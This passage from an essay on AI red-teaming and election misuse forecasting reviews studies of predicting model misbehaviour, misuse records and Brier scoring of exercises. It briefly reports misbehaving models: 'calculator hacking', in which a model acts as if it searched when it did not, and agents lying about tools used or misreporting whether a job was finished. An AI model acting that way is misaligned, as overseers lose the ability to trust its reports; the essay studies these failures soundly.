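They compared this simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had previously made models misbehave, so it resembles a red team's list. They checked whether each method could predict if a type of prohibited content would become more or less common with a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the usual test seven times.

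Seven out of 13 is about what a coin toss would give. In three of the six misses, however, the difficult prompts had produced no extremist content from either model, so they predicted no difference in either direction. Excluding those three, the difficult prompts were right in seven of ten cases. The result isn't encouraging, and the sample is too small to be conclusive, but this is the most direct evidence available on the predictive validity of adversarial tests.

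The simulation's worst mistake involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, though it was more useful where the rates had changed a lot.

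Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could replace them. People contributed WildChat's conversations in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five newer models write replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

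The predictions were surprisingly good for such old data. For three of the models, they were off by a factor of about three on average, and across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures in AI agents' work, such as lying about which tools they had used or misreporting whether a job was finished, than for other categories. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

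This weakness matters for influence operations because someone who uses AI agents to run hundreds of fake accounts is doing the kind of work that WildChat lacks, and is unlikely to have volunteered the transcripts. None of the 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll tracked concerned elections either. Their results suggest that ordinary conversations can predict ordinary failures, such as chatbots giving voters wrong dates, but are much less useful for anticipating covert propaganda.

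### People who change their approach

A real attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request, switch to another tool or hire an actor. The forecasts above leave this out. Williams and colleagues' conversations probably included some deliberate misuse, but each test ended after one new reply, so nobody could respond to it.

Records of real misuse do include people who adapt. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, classifies 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common goal was influencing public opinion, at 27%. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the ordinary abilities of AI tools instead of attacking the tools themselves.

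Almost all the attacks on AI systems in the collection were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two outside research: a tool that let artists protect their work from AI companies, and a chatbot with its restrictions removed. Red teams that spend most of their time on elaborate ways around safeguards may therefore be testing techniques that few misusers need. The evidence for this is limited, because a journalist who finds a fake article usually can't tell which prompts produced it.

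The collection is also useful for checking content validity. Impersonation was the most common tactic, and Marchal and colleagues linked it to audio 28 times, to video 21 times and to text only three times. A red team that tested only chatbots would have missed most of the impersonation. But Marchal and colleagues didn't compare the collection with earlier test scores, so it can't show whether those scores predicted the misuse.

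Anthropic was better placed to make that comparison because it had both tested Claude and seen how people used it. Its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) describes more than a dozen rounds of testing with outside policy experts. Anthropic says that it and its partners might consider how bad actors could target voters or create disinformation when planning such tests.

Elections accounted for less than 0.5% of Claude use in 2024, though the share rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. In about two-thirds of election conversations around that vote, people asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. Anthropic took about 100 enforcement actions worldwide over elections that year. The violations it found around the US vote mainly involved political campaigning, which its rules banned.

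These figures don't show that the tests had focused on the wrong threats, since Claude produced only text and its refusals may have sent propagandists elsewhere. The review gives no test scores by threat, so outsiders can't check whether the weakest areas in testing had the most violations. Lawfare noted that Anthropic's tool for analysing large numbers of conversations was first used on elections during the US campaign, too late for that year's votes in India and Britain.

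By the 2026 midterms, Anthropic was using a set of 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections, according to its *Election safeguards update*. Half were harmful requests. Starting from real conversations should help the prompts cover what people actually ask, though testers can't learn from them what people will ask after discovering a new use. An outside analysis, *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, used data released by Anthropic to estimate that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May.

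| Work | What it covers | Deliberate misuse | Could people adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecasts of rare harmful answers | Simulated by an AI model | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT | Some, mixed with ordinary use | No |
| Sheahan and Carroll | Forecasts from public conversations | Probably little | No |
| Marchal and colleagues | Record of reported misuse | Yes | Yes, but there was no forecast |
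| Anthropic | Record of election use of Claude | Yes | Yes, but it published no forecast |

Experiments with people could fill part of this gap. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that red teaming usually stops once a model produces something harmful, without testing what a person could do with it. They propose giving some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then dividing the first group's performance by the second's. If people with AI made 20 convincing fake recordings in a day and people without it made four, the ratio would be five. Participants could rephrase requests and combine tools, as attackers do.

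This ratio can be low even when a model complies every time. For example, a human impersonator could have recorded Steve Kramer's fake Biden call. Researchers can't ethically let participants disrupt a real election, so they need a harmless substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest trusting a substitute only if it has been shown to predict performance on similar tasks, such as by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in results. Such an experiment still couldn't show how many people would want to misuse the model.

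### Scoring an exercise as a forecast

Tabletop exercises involve people who adapt, at least when one team plays the attackers, but they usually don't assign a probability to each threat. If they did, researchers could evaluate the forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

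Suppose two planners had made these invented forecasts in December 2023 about the coming year:

| Event | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A call in a politician's cloned voice tells voters to stay at home | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.09 |
| US agencies blame China for an AI video of a candidate destroying ballots | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
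| A chatbot's false ballot deadlines reach a million people | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.42** | | **0.15** |

Anna did worse than she would have by answering 50% every time. Comparing coverage would not have shown this, because both planners listed all three threats.

The White House drill can't be scored this way because its script doesn't show how likely the organisers thought the Chinese video was. If they gave it a 1% chance and rehearsed it because it would be hard to handle, their squared error was 0.0001. If they gave it a 90% chance, their squared error was 0.81. Ratings such as "likely" can't be scored either until somebody says what probability they stand for.

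General predictions are no better. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, Anthropic wrote, "We expect that 2024 will see surprising uses of AI systems". This was sensible, but so broad that it was almost certain to come true.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, also discourages exaggeration. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 from forecasting 30% and 0.30 from forecasting 60%. An organiser who exaggerated a risk to frighten an audience could therefore expect a worse score once the outcome was known.

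Some forecasts about deepfakes can be scored against what happened. *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asked whether any politician in a G20 country would blame a defeat on a deepfake before 2025. The 187 forecasters collectively gave this a 1% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as "no", for a Brier score of 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, asked whether such a video would get two million views during the 2018 campaign. Forecasters gave it a 20% chance and it didn't happen, for a score of 0.04.

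A third forecast's score could depend on how its wording is interpreted. In Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), forecasters gave a 66% chance that Meta would report an AI-driven network of fake accounts that tried to influence the 2024 presidential election. They would score 0.12 for a yes and 0.44 for a no. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a network that used AI only for its profile pictures was "AI-driven".

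A low score doesn't always show skill, because anyone who assumed that unusual things won't happen would also have done well on the question about defeated politicians. Forecasters therefore need a simple baseline to beat, such as the rate at the last election. Williams and colleagues used the previous model's behaviour as a baseline and found that their simulation was less impressive overall than its best results suggested.

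The score also doesn't reflect how much harm an event does. If one of 100 unlikely threats happens, a planner who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.0099, and one who gave each 0% scores 0.01. That difference is negligible, even if the threat that happened closed every polling place in a city. Organisers would have to record the expected harm separately.

For an exercise to work as a forecast, its organisers would need to write down several things before it began:

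- **The event.** A stranger should be able to decide whether it happened, so it needs a deadline, a place and a named judge. Kramer's lawyers argued that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in New Hampshire, and a forecast about "a candidate's voice" could have ended in the same dispute.
- **The probabilities.** Each participant should give them before play starts, because a day of vivid fakes may make every threat seem more likely.
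- **The details.** Actor, medium, target and audience size each need a forecast of their own. Otherwise a staged Russian video could pass as a correct prediction of a Chinese deepfake.
- **Attempts and successes.** If officials prepare well and an attack fails, a forecast that people would try it was still right.
- **The reason for including it.** Organisers should note whether they think a threat is likely or merely hard to handle.
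- **Something not on the list.** Organisers can give a probability that a serious kind of misuse will appear that none of their scenarios included.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the types of misbehaviour, the predicted rates, the scoring rule and the period they would measure, from 7 to 21 days after release. They also predicted that no new type of misbehaviour would appear in more than about three of every 100,000 replies. After the release, but before looking at the results, they changed their method and registered new predictions. They later found that they had copied one figure as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better. Readers can judge the effect of each change because the earlier versions are public.

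Election officials have reasons not to publish their forecasts before a vote. A list of likely attacks could prompt someone to try one, and a high probability that people will claim fraud might be mistaken for an official prediction of fraud. An independent body could keep the forecasts sealed until the result was final. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous experiments, in which government AI safety institutes would hold the plans in restricted archives.

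One exercise would still give only a handful of results, and Ben's good score over three events could easily be luck. If ten exercises used the same 30 events, their organisers could compare groups and see, for instance, whether county clerks predicted attacks on election offices better than intelligence officials did.
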